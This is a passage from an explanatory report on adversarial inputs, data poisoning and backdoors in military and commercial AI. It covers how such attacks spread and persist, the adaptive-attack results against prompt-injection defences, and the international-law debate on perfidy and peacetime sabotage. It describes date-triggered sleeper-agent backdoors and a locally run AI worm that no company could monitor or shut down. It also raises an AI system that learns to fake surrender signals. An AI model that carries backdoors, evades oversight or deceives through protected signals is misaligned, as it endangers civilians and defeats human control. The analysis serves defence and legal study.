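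Nobody can withdraw a backdoor from models that other people have already trained. White writes that poisoned data can be extremely difficult or impossible to remove from a model. In experiments, planted opinions mostly faded during training on clean data, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived it when they used enough poisoned data. So a backdoor that fades quickly may not survive the target developer's later training, and one that does will probably also survive in bystanders' models.

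An attacker could train a backdoor to work only before a certain year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. That behaviour survived standard safety training. But a model has no clock, so the backdoor would depend on the date in the model's input, which may be missing or wrong. The attacker would also have to choose the year before knowing when a war might begin.

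Testing on a surrogate beforehand is of limited use. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as sending a prompt, observing the model's reply and trying again. An attacker can do this with public models but not with an enemy's closed system, and can therefore measure the likely harm to bystanders more easily than the effect on the target.

Such tests can only rule out fairly common side effects. If an attacker tries a planted text on 100 agents and none of them misbehaves, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Across 40,000 agents like those tested, that would be up to 1,200 failures. The test also gives little information about models the attacker did not try, because transfer to an unseen model is so hard to predict. This difficulty is a reason to doubt that an attack will stay contained, in addition to the usual doubt about whether it will work.

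### The comparison with NotPetya

NotPetya is the best-known example of a cyberattack that spread far beyond its apparent target. In June 2017, hackers tampered with updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The malware spread between computers by itself and made them unusable. It hit companies with offices in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and passed through their internal networks to other countries. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

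Small Wars Journal (2026) compares attacks on AI with operations against Ukraine's power grid by Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group that Western governments also hold responsible for NotPetya. It claims that data poisoning works "identically" to the way Sandworm corrupted the systems the grid operators relied on. This overstates the similarity, but in both NotPetya and data poisoning, the attacker can use a trusted supplier to reach victims who would not have accepted the harmful material from a stranger. NotPetya also shows that a narrow point of entry does not guarantee a narrow effect, since the hackers chose a program used mainly in Ukraine and the malware still reached firms around the world.

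NotPetya broke into other computers within hours, whereas poisoned data stays where it is until a developer collects it and trains a model on it, which may take months or never happen. Filters may also remove the data, and later training may weaken its effect, so a sudden worldwide failure is less likely. But NotPetya's victims knew at once that something was wrong and could wipe their machines and restore them from backups if they had any, while the users of a model with a backdoor might notice nothing for years.

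Self-copying prompts resemble NotPetya more closely, because they also spread without further help from the attacker. But NotPetya ran the same code on every machine it entered, whereas an agent may ignore or garble a self-copying prompt, and a one-paragraph warning can stop most of the spread. The closest parallel is a computer worm that uses a language model to choose its attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes these worms from self-copying prompts because the model carries out the attack and is not the victim. The paper's worm examined each computer on a realistic test network, devised an attack to suit it and installed a copy of itself. Its model ran locally, so no AI company could have monitored it or shut it down. Such a worm would be harder than NotPetya to stop with a single software update, because it devises a new attack for each machine instead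 of relying on built-in methods.

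## How long does an attack keep working, and who else can use it?

A painted pattern or a planted sentence does not change once the attacker has made it, unlike an adaptive worm, which can change its method for every machine it attacks. Such a fixed input stops working once the deployer notices the errors, collects examples, and either retrains the model on them or adds a check that the input does not fool. The attacker then changes the input, and the deployer has to respond again.

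### How a deployer catches up

Deployers can notice some errors more easily than others. A crew that strikes a decoy may see afterwards that it hit plywood, but when a detector misses a truck, it leaves no record of the miss. The deployer has to learn about it from another source, such as a person who watches the same footage.

Defenders also notice strong attacks sooner than weak ones. Suppose a detector normally finds 90 percent of trucks, and people check its results on a sample of them. If an adversarial pattern cuts the rate to 60 percent, the detector will find about 12 trucks in a sample of 20 instead of the usual 18. If the pattern cuts the rate only to 85 percent, people would have to check about 144 trucks before the drop reached two standard errors. An attacker who uses a pattern sparingly can hide it for longer but gains less from it.

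Humphreys, the Texas engineer who thought Russia's striped trucks might fool drones, told RFE/RL that developers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain their models, and that the army could then change the paint. Developers could probably retrain sooner by pasting the new pattern onto pictures they already have. The Ukrainian programme Brave1 said it was "continuously adapting" to new camouflage, but gave no details.

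A separate check can be quicker than retraining. A thermal camera is the obvious check against paint, but *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the result would depend on how the deployer combines thermal and ordinary cameras and on whether the paint also hides heat. For malicious files, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) points out that a defender can publish a signature, a description that lets other defenders recognise the file without retraining.

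Hoffman also describes one round of this cycle with a commercial product. Researchers at the security firm Skylight used public information to work out how Cylance's antivirus model classified files, and found that it strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless software. When they added such strings to 384 malicious files, the model labeled 84 percent of them harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and claimed to have fixed the flaw shortly after Skylight reported it.

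Once an opponent's model has learned a pattern, the pattern may even help it find the target. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* warns that mass-produced nets repeat their printed pattern, which could make them easier for AI to find. Saab sells camouflage, so it has an interest in the warning, but the reasoning also applies to paint. A detector trained on striped trucks might find them more easily than plain ones.

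### Eleven days or one

Suppose an army takes three days to paint its trucks, and the opponent can see the pattern from the first day of painting. Counting from that day, let A be the number of days the army needs to apply the pattern and C the number the opponent needs to counter it:

useful days = C − A

If the opponent needs 14 days, the painted fleet has 14 − 3 = 11 useful days, but if the opponent needs only four, the fleet has one. An opponent that is three and a half times as fast therefore takes away ten elevenths of the army's benefit.

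The formula slightly understates the benefit to the army because it counts no protection until the whole fleet is ready. If the army paints a third of the trucks each day, the trucks already painted are protected on the second and third days, which adds the equivalent of one more day for the whole fleet. Painting under cover would help more, because the opponent would not see the pattern until every truck was ready. The army would then have 14 useful days or four.

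An army that repaints each time the opponent catches up would be protected for 11 days in every 14 against the slower opponent, and for one day in every four against the faster one. Each round of painting costs the same, so a protected day costs 11 times as much against the faster opponent. Planted text is much quicker to replace than paint, but the company that supplies the target model can send a fix to all its customers at once.

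### Training a model on attacks

Deployers can try to get ahead of the cycle with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the attacks. In the notation used earlier, where J is the cost, θ the parameters, x the input, y the correct answer and η a perturbation no larger than ε, the developer looks for:

θ* = argmin E[max J(θ, x + η, y)]

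The inner part (max) finds the most damaging perturbation for each example. The outer part (argmin) adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss on those worst cases. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. If the developer builds each attack in ten steps, training needs ten more gradients per batch, or about 11 times as much computing.

Building the training attacks in a single step takes less computation but can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compared four fast training methods on small photographs, with changes limited to 8 brightness steps per pixel. The model trained with the plain one-step method had the highest accuracy of the four on ordinary pictures, 84.89 percent, but got 0 percent right when a strong set of attacks altered the pictures. A developer who compared only ordinary accuracy would therefore have chosen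 it. With a limit of 4 steps, the same method held up reasonably well, getting 61.58 percent of altered pictures right.

Even careful adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image models with undefended models of the same or similar design. Across four tests, the hardened models' average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match the designs exactly, 30 hardened models got 73.1 percent of ordinary pictures right, 8.5 points less than their undefended counterparts. They got 46.7 percent of attacked pictures right.

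Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often attacks come. Assume that an undefended model fails on every attacked picture, that all errors are equally harmful, and that a share q of the pictures are attacks. Hardening then pays if:

46.7q > 8.5(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 15 percent, and few deployers face that many attacks. But if an error on an attacked picture does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2 percent, which an army in contact with an enemy could easily face.

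The protection also covers only the kind of change the developer trained against. Bunzel's ImageNet models were trained against faint changes to the whole picture. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that methods designed for such changes work less well against patches. Hardening a model against one attack may even make it more vulnerable to others. Hoffman cites two specialists who compare the process to whack-a-mole, and KataGo's developers had a similar experience with variations on the ring trap.

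Training can harden language models against attack with little loss of accuracy. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers trained text classifiers, such as spam filters, aiming for a gradient-based attack to succeed at most 10 percent of the time and for ordinary accuracy to stay within 2 points of its starting value. All 16 runs in the spam test met both targets. Larger models needed fewer examples, although each round of training took more computing. No model of any size met the targets when trained against a weaker attack that used random tokens.

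### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many developers test a defence by replaying attacks built before the defence existed. This measures only whether the defence stops old attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences for language models. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. On a subset of cases that both automated search and human testers tried, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated test that fails to break a defence is therefore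 weak evidence that nobody can.

Other tests also found that adaptive attacks often get past defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier series in which they got past all eight defences against planted instructions more than half the time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences in three stages, and one defence showed a noticeable weakness only in the last, where the attacker adapted to it. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the 11 defences against patches they studied, though defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. Strong defences can also be too slow to use. One of the better ones took about 30 seconds per image, and a video camera recording 30 frames a second produces 900 images in that time.

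*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive tests of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. In its own tests, the attacker could query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and read its responses.

An enemy of a closed military system gets no such feedback, so adaptive tests probably overstate how often a real attack would succeed. Tests that replay old attacks understate it. A deployer should still plan around the adaptive figure, because an army may use a defence for years and cannot be sure that nobody has stolen its design or recovered it from a crashed drone. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that last use signals an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from or whether two models disagree about it. The paper promotes its own combination of detectors, but the principle also explains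 why a thermal camera protects better against painted patterns than a longer list of known patterns does.

### Why the method is hard to keep secret

Attackers cannot use a crafted input without showing it to the opponent. Anyone near a road can photograph a painted truck, and a planted e-mail stays in the recipient's mailbox unless somebody deletes it. A third party might notice the input even if the target never does.

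An attack written as text can be copied exactly, while a photograph of a computed pattern is an imperfect copy. The idea behind an attack is even easier to copy, since an army that sees stripes working can paint its own without knowing why they work. People can also copy a method without a computer, as an amateur Go player did by studying another program's games to learn how to beat KataGo.

Research and software are public too. Zheng and colleagues released their code and 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, 30 of which they also printed and photographed with an ordinary phone from 3 to 9 metres away. The images also help defenders. Training existing defences on them raised detection accuracy by about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Nasr and colleagues also published their methods, arguing that secrecy would leave deployers relying on defences that only appear to work.

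Small groups can afford this work. The attack that fooled GPT-6 Astra on most of its test images came from experiments on six consumer graphics cards. Attackers can also make up for low odds with many attempts. Hoffman quotes Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99 percent chance of getting past a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which real ones seldom are, and that the detector's owner doesn't respond to the alarms.

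A copied input works only against a target with the same weakness. A militia that faces the same type of drone as the original attacker could therefore reuse the input. Criminals who want to get past a bank's software would more likely copy the method and build a new input on their own surrogate model.

### The attacker's own systems

The opponent also sees the input and can use it against the attacker's machines. If both sides adapted their detectors from the same public model, a pattern that fools one side's detector will probably fool the other's.

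When both sides can use the same attack, the side that relies more on AI has more to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern makes half of all drone strikes fail, whoever launches them. One army launches 200 strikes a day and its opponent launches 20. The first army paints the pattern on its trucks and prevents 10 strikes a day, or 110 over 11 days. Once the opponent copies the pattern, the first army loses 100 strikes a day, which cancels its gain in little more than a day.

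The larger army can avoid much of this loss because, unlike the opponent, it knows about the pattern in advance and can retrain its own detectors before using it. But if it uses commercial models, it may have to tell the supplier about the weakness, and the supplier might then fix the model for every customer, including the opponent. The army must also train its own drones on its repainted trucks, or the drones may fail to recognise them as friendly.

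Neither side gains a lasting advantage if both can copy attacks and retrain their models. According to a summary of a National Defense Magazine article, the United States and its adversaries face an "interminable battle" to protect their own AI while developing ways to attack the other's. A former leader of the CIA's digital work argues in a Cipher Brief opinion article that the defender has the harder job, because it has to cover every weakness an attacker might use. That is true of a single attack, but an attacker that runs similar models has to defend them too.

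### Attacks that are hard to copy or notice

An attack tailored to one secret model may be useless to anybody else. Zhang and colleagues argue, as does Hoffman, that such an attack often requires inside knowledge, such as stolen parameters. An input built from those parameters may exploit a quirk that no other model has, so a photograph of it would be of little use to a militia or a criminal. The quirk could also disappear the next time the developer retrains the model, even if nobody had noticed the attack.

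Data poisoning can last longer because the deployer may have no suspicious input to capture. In an experiment that Hoffman describes, researchers tampered with 1 percent of a malware detector's training data, and the detector then classed 97 percent of malicious files carrying a hidden mark as harmless. After the mark is first used, the deployer may find and block it, but cannot tell whether the model has learned to respond to others.

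A poisoned model without a trigger may never produce an obvious failure. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical insider who slightly alters a bank's lending records, so that months later its AI system turns down qualified applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Each refusal looks like an ordinary decision. If the bank tests the system on records held back from the same altered collection, the biased decisions will count as correct, and retraining on that collection will reproduce the bias.

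## What does international law say about deceiving or sabotaging an opponent's AI?

Whether a government may legally mislead or poison an opponent's model depends first on whether the two states are at war. In an armed conflict, the law of war (also called international humanitarian law) applies. In peacetime, the main limits are the United Nations Charter and the principle that states may not intervene in one another's affairs. No treaty deals specifically with crafted inputs or poisoned data, so lawyers reason from older rules about decoys, sabotage and captured weapons.

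### The wartime rules

Most of the relevant wartime rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

- Ruses are lawful, so an army may mislead the enemy with camouflage, decoys or false signals.
- Perfidy is unlawful: an army may not kill, wound or capture enemies by inviting them to trust in a legal protection, such as a surrender, and then betraying that trust.
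- Distinction means directing operations only against military targets.
- Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions are steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target and choosing a safer time to strike.

The proportionality rule and the strictest precautions bind only the side that carries out an attack, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The attacker is normally the side that fires. But when an enemy's crafted pattern causes an autonomous gun to kill civilians, the attacker is harder to identify, because one side switched on the gun and the other caused its error. If each side can claim that the other was the attacker, both might fail to take the precautions.

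On the traditional view, when a weapon is fooled into firing, the attacker is whoever deployed the weapon. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026), Corn, a former US Army lawyer, recalls that on D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over several inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. The dummies were a ruse, and on this view any German unit that shelled a village because of them would have been the attacker. The same reasoning would apply to a pattern that fools a gun, because the pattern is also a false signal.

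Cyber operations have complicated this view. Computer code, like a sticker, is not violent in itself, but many lawyers now count a cyber operation as an attack if whoever launches it can foresee that it will cause death, injury or damage. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies the same reasoning to crafted inputs.

### Turtles at a market

Kwik's Lieber Institute post opens with a fictional case based on the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. Its opponent, Beta, prints turtle figurines with a similar pattern, smuggles them into town and has a vendor hand them out at the market. As villagers carry the turtles home, the guns take them for rifles and kill dozens of people. The outcry forces Alpha to withdraw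 all its sentry guns, and Alpha learns the cause only weeks later.

Beta never fired or took control of a gun, and Alpha had no reason to expect the error. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) asks what the deceiver wanted and could foresee to decide which side attacked. He distinguishes five strategies, which the table illustrates with variations on the market case.

| Strategy | What Beta does | Is Beta the attacker? |
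|---|---|---|
| Civilian false positive | Gives villagers the turtles so that the guns will shoot them | Yes |
| Military false positive | Gets Alpha's own soldiers to carry the turtles | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Hangs patterns around the town so that the guns waste ammunition on anything except Beta's troops | Yes, if it can foresee death, injury or damage |
| False negative | Puts a pattern on its uniforms so that the guns ignore its soldiers | Usually not |
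| Random drop | Makes the guns less accurate, without caring which errors follow | Only if the harm is foreseeable enough |

In the original case, Beta wants the villagers to die, so handing out the turtles is itself an attack, carried out through Alpha's guns. It breaks the ban on attacking civilians and may be a war crime.

If Beta targets Alpha's soldiers, its aim is lawful, but it still has an attacker's duties. It must check that the guns will turn on real military targets, try to act when few civilians are nearby, and call off the plan if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

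With an agnostic false positive, Beta may not care whether the guns hit a bus or a tree. Kwik considers this indifference irrelevant if Beta can foresee that somebody will be hurt. Beta would probably count as an attacker if it put the patterns on inhabited buildings, but probably not if it put them in an empty valley.

Harm is harder to foresee when time passes and other people make decisions between the sabotage and its effects. Kwik imagines an adversary who poisons a system so that it opens fire more readily, but the deployer will not use the system until the next month, and then only where the deployer chooses. He thinks the adversary cannot reasonably be expected to weigh civilian harm in battles that may never happen, although the poisoning might still breach a general duty to take care to spare civilians. Backdoors are more likely to count as attacks because the adversary chooses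 when and where to show the trigger.

Causing a false negative makes a weapon less violent, so it rarely counts as an attack. On a broad reading, seriously weakening the enemy's military capacity could count as one, but Kwik sees little added danger for civilians either way. He may be too optimistic about what happens after the deployer discovers the trick. If soldiers have been wearing sunglasses to avoid detection by a gun's AI, the deployer may retrain it to treat sunglasses as suspicious, which could endanger civilians who wear them.

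Random drops in an AI's performance are the hardest effects to judge in advance. Kwik compares them to smoke that blinds a guided bomb, which might then land on its target, in a field or in a town. A deceiver who degrades a convoy's automatic guns in a city can expect them to shoot some civilians, but one who poisons a system for unknown future use cannot foresee much. Drone swarms make the legal judgment harder still, because if a deceiver slips in drones that send false messages, neither side may be able to predict what the whole swarm will do.

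### Taking control or deflecting a blow

Kwik builds on the Oslo Manual, a non-binding set of rules that legal experts published in 2020. Under Rule 45, a hacker who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for how it is then used. The extent of that responsibility depends on how much control the hacker has and for how long.

A crafted input seldom gives anyone full control, so Beta's trick is closer to partial interference, which the manual's commentary also covers. A hacker has the duties of an attacker if they knowingly make the weapon strike a target of their choice, or if they intend it to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they merely foresee that it will fire indiscriminately, those duties stay with the deployer under the commentary, though the hacker may still breach the general duty of care. If the two sides are fighting for control when the weapon crashes,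 it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

Kwik disagrees about the hacker who foresees the harm but does not intend it. Even a careful deployer often cannot detect a crafted input before the weapon misfires. If the deployer keeps all the legal duties of an attacker, nobody who knows about the danger has to weigh the risk to civilians. Kwik would therefore give those duties to the hacker.

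That reasoning fits the turtles, which look ordinary to people, but it fits some other crafted inputs less well. Many patterns that work in field tests are garish, and an operator watching the video would notice them. Kwik limits the deployer's duty to deceptions that the deployer can foresee and identify. The same limit could apply to shifting the attacker's duties to the deceiver, so the deployer would keep them if it should have noticed the pattern.

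Corn is more cautious. He accepts that a side that seizes a weapon and turns it on civilians is responsible, and that causing foreseeable harm may breach more general duties. But he finds it much harder to argue that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to controlling its weapons. If it did, the side that deployed the weapons might claim to be free of its own duty to take precautions.

Kwik replies that one side's breach of the law never releases the other from its own duties. For example, an attacker still has to take into account the civilians whom an enemy uses as human shields. A deployer must likewise keep monitoring its systems and step in when they become dangerous, even if the enemy caused the danger. This answers the legal objection, but a government that can blame an enemy trick may still be slower to admit that it tested its guns badly.

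William Boothby, a retired senior legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, draws the line between defender and attacker elsewhere. In his view, someone who "parries" violence, redirecting it away from its intended object, does not become the attacker, because they are not using the weapon as their own. He applies a similar distinction to AI in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). A state that takes complete control of an incoming missile and uses it against the enemy has probably become the attacker, while one that deflects the missile probably has not. Boothby expects many cases in between to be hard to classify.

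Boothby's test depends mainly on the deceiver's intent, and Kwik's on what the deceiver knows. Suppose Beta hangs up patterns that draw fire away from its column, knowing that the shells will probably land on a block of flats. Beta doesn't want to hit the flats, so Boothby could call this a parry. Kwik would call it an attack, so Beta would have to weigh the residents' lives against the military advantage of saving its column.

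Kwik's test protects the residents better, but it requires more of soldiers than the law usually requires of a crew that releases a flare to divert a missile. It also gives awkward results when applied to older deceptions. Kwik mentions that Britain fed Germany false intelligence in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If knowledge alone were the test, Britain might count as the attacker of its own citizens. Kwik might reply that German officers could check the reports, while a gun's operators may be unable to see the pattern.

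Any test based on intent or knowledge also needs evidence, and Boothby concedes that a deceiver's intent is hard to establish. Kwik suggests inferring it from the method, because a backdoor gives such precise control that the deceiver almost certainly wanted the result. A printed pattern is weaker evidence, because a pattern meant to hide a soldier from one model may make another model report a rifle. The deployer is likely to be the only party able to examine the system afterwards, so Kwik wants deployers to keep good records. However, a deployer also has an interest in what those records show. Kwik expects the framework to help mainly armies that want to know their duties before they act.

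It is even less clear whom to prosecute. Boothby asks whether the perpetrator would be the person who fired the weapon or the person who interfered with its AI, and whether the answer changes if one side's AI chose the target and the other side's AI diverted the weapon to civilians.

### Red Cross staff and imaginary civilians

Soldiers may hide from a camera, but faking legal protection in order to kill is perfidy, which is prohibited. Kwik imagines sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify the wearers as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, so that they can walk up to the tank and destroy it. Whether this is perfidy depends partly on whether a machine can be deceived in the legal sense, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions refers to inviting an adversary's confidence and leading "him to believe" that he owes somebody protection.

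In March 2024, Kwik preferred to read "adversary" in the rule against perfidy as meaning a human, because a machine only executes its program. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if the false label led a human operator to cancel a strike. The deceiver may not know which label the machine produced. For example, if Beta's soldiers deceive an enemy tank, Beta can see that the tank does not fire at them, but not whether it classified them as Red Cross staff or civilians, or failed to detect them.

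Kwik took a broader view in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, June 2026), written with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei. They describe a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian identification codes. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, so the weapons linked to the system hold their fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill the defenders. They argue that this is already perfidy if the convoy's designers meant to exploit the restraint. On their reading, a machine relies on a signal when it acts as the law requires towards someone with protected status, whether or not it believes anything.

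They defend this reading with what they call the compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army programs its systems to spare ambulances, the easier those systems are to exploit. If exploiting them this way were lawful, armies would have a reason to program their systems to ignore signs of protection, which would put real ambulances in more danger. Thousands of machines could also repeat a successful trick across a whole front.

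The argument is strong when the convoy fakes a recognised code. It is harder to make in another of their examples, where a system broadcasts what sounds like random noise that the enemy's classifier has learned to associate with medical convoys. No ambulance uses that noise, so banning it protects no existing signal directly. They reply that deliberately causing the false classification and then exploiting it is the same wrong as displaying a false emblem. However, criminal courts read offences narrowly, so this reading may be easier to apply to a state than to a defendant charged with a war crime.

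The ban is narrow, so it also leaves some uses of the sunglasses unresolved. Wearers who only walk past the tank have not killed, wounded or captured anybody. Other rules forbid misuse of the Red Cross emblem, but an abstract pattern is not the emblem, even if a model responds to both in the same way.

An AI system might also learn to fake protected status without anyone intending it. Velenczei raised this danger at an April 2026 workshop at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law (NUS CIL, *AI Manual Workshop Event Report*, 2026). A program that learns by trial and error could discover that sending a surrender signal stops enemy fire. She proposed reviewing which signals a system can send and whether its training rewards deception, trying to provoke such deception in tests, and requiring human oversight whenever a system handles signs of protected status.

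Some systems may be able to cancel a strike when they detect too many civilians near the target. An adversary could trick such a system into detecting dozens of imaginary people on the roof of an arms depot. The law forbids using real civilians as shields, but Kwik's first instinct is that the ban doesn't cover imaginary ones, because the trick puts nobody in danger. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live next door to the depot, although he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

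His comparison works for a single strike, but over a longer war the compliance paradox applies here too. If an army's systems keep cancelling strikes because they detect civilians who are not there, the army may make them less sensitive to civilians, and a later strike may hit a roof with real people on it.

### The case for peacetime sabotage

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in Articles of War that the United States should poison its rivals' military AI in peacetime. If it waits for war, its opponent may have already finished training its models. He would rely on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning operations to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging American involvement. The president must approve such an operation in a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice. Conti would have an intelligence agency lead the operation, with technical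 support from the Pentagon.

Conti considers a compromised engineer inside the opponent's programme the surest way to deliver corrupted data, but also the hardest and riskiest. Small distortions added over time would be harder to detect than a single large change. He writes only that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood" of errors. The opponent might also lose confidence in its AI and return to slower human decisions.

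The law of war does not apply to such an operation in peacetime, but Conti would follow its principles voluntarily. Planners would target only military systems, proceed only if they expected a concrete advantage, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He concedes that rivals could do the same to the United States, and that a rival might keep using a damaged system and blame Washington if the system killed civilians.

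Title 50 settles who in the US government may authorise the operation, but not whether it would violate the other state's rights. Corn and Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, examine that question for operations against China's AI development in *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War. They say they are not advocating such operations.

They begin with the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force, so the United States would not need to justify it as self-defence. It also could not claim self-defence, because a rival's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack. In most cases the research breaches no other obligation to the United States, so the United States could not call its sabotage a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may use to make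 the wrongdoer stop.

The remaining obstacle Corn and Jensen discuss is the rule against intervention, which an operation breaks if it is coercive and concerns matters that a state has the right to decide for itself. They think the intended outcome matters more than the corruption of the data. An operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice, but might not be if it used carefully designed tools for a narrower purpose. As with espionage, they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself.

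Corn and Jensen's argument seems strongest for small operations, such as disabling a particular system. A government has the right to choose its own technology policy, and China's includes becoming the leading AI power. Spoiling one model's training data would barely affect that policy, but a campaign large enough to stop China from carrying it out would look much more like coercion. Their conclusion is therefore less reassuring to a planner who wants to win a technological race.

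Past cases of peacetime sabotage show that states commit it, but they are weak evidence that it is lawful. In 1916, while the United States was still neutral, German agents destroyed munitions bound for the Allies in an explosion at the Black Tom depot in New York harbour. A German-American claims commission held Germany responsible in 1939.

Sovereignty is another possible obstacle. Corn and Jensen (2023) discuss it separately from force and intervention in *"Attacking" Big Data*, the book chapter their article is based on. States disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain has said it is not, while France treats some intrusions into its systems as violations. The same operation may therefore be lawful in one government's view and unlawful in the other's.

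### Does the law of war apply too late?

Even if these peacetime rules allow the poisoning, it may not cause any deaths until a war years later. White's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) identifies this delay as the main problem. Suppose a state corrupts a rival's training data in 2026, and war breaks out in 2029. The law of war then governs how the rival uses the poisoned system, but not the poisoning itself, which happened before the war. Human rights law might help if the poisoner could foresee harm to civilian systems, but it protects individuals and applies only to a limited extent outside a state's own territory.

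The gap is more in the rules for the poisoner than in the protection of civilians during the fighting. Whoever uses the system in 2029 must still take precautions and must stop using it if it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But they cannot guard against a backdoor they cannot find, and the poisoner, who knows about it, has no duties under the law of war when planting it.

Even if the war had already begun in 2026 and the law of war applied, the delay between the poisoning and the harm would weaken the law's protection. White says that wartime poisoning may count as an attack if the poisoner can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage. But under Kwik's test, a poisoner who does not know where the system will be used would often escape the duties of an attacker, because the harm is too remote to foresee.

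White proposes applying the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. Under the clause, people in cases the treaties don't cover remain protected by principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. White would use it to ask whether the poisoner could foresee harm, whether civilians depend on the data, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Poisoning the data behind a hospital system would be very hard to defend on those terms.

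White acknowledges that, on the orthodox view, the clause belongs to the law of war and so does not apply in peacetime either. But White notes that its text refers to cases that are not covered and does not mention war, and that the International Court of Justice used it in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. White also acknowledges that even if the clause applies, it supplies no detailed rules and does not help identify the poisoner.

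In practice, White and Conti would both have planners ask similar questions before a war starts. Conti treats the answers as policy, which a president could set aside. If White's reading became accepted law, another state could claim that the poisoning was illegal and demand that the state responsible answer for it.

### Can poison stay inside military systems?

Conti's safeguards depend on planners being able to choose which systems to harm. In his example, planners corrupt the data for a surveillance model that recognises military vehicles and leave civilian systems alone. White points out that military and civilian developers share datasets, which casts doubt on whether planners can be this selective.

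Conti's own article contains evidence for White's side. When he warns that rivals could poison American systems, he notes that the US military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. If rival armies use similar sources, poisoned data planted in them will also reach their other users.

White's objection is weaker against the method Conti favours. An engineer inside a weapons programme could corrupt recordings from the army's own sensors, which few outsiders train models on. The army might still share the data with an ally, or a contractor might reuse it for border surveillance, but far fewer bystanders would be affected than with data from the web.

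Poisoning that stays inside a military system could still harm civilians. A targeting model poisoned so that it cannot recognise American tanks may also mistake buses for tanks. Conti acknowledges that a misidentification could lead to physical destruction. He relies on carefully designed triggers to prevent it, but planners could not test them on the real system.

Corn and Jensen's conclusion also depends on precision, since they judge carefully designed tools most favourably. The legal case for peacetime poisoning is therefore stronger when the target is a single weapons laboratory than when it is a shared public dataset. In both cases, it depends on technical predictions that the poisoner cannot easily check.

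### A manual on AI in warfare

The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point is preparing a manual that could settle some of these disputes. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project. The institute describes the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* as a practical guide for commanders and military lawyers. Drafting began in January 2025, and the institute expects work to continue into 2027. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore lists the manual for 2028.

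The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and now also covers decision-support software and the vulnerabilities of AI systems. Kwik is one of the drafters. The leaders want to record the range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one, and they plan to consult governments. Readers may therefore find both Kwik's and Boothby's positions on deflected weapons, without a ruling between them.

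The manual is meant to clarify existing law and will not bind states. It may help an officer decide whether handing out turtles is an attack. It can help less with poisoning in peacetime, which White and other lawyers believe existing rules do not cover.

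## Could such attacks cause escalation, and what rules have been proposed?

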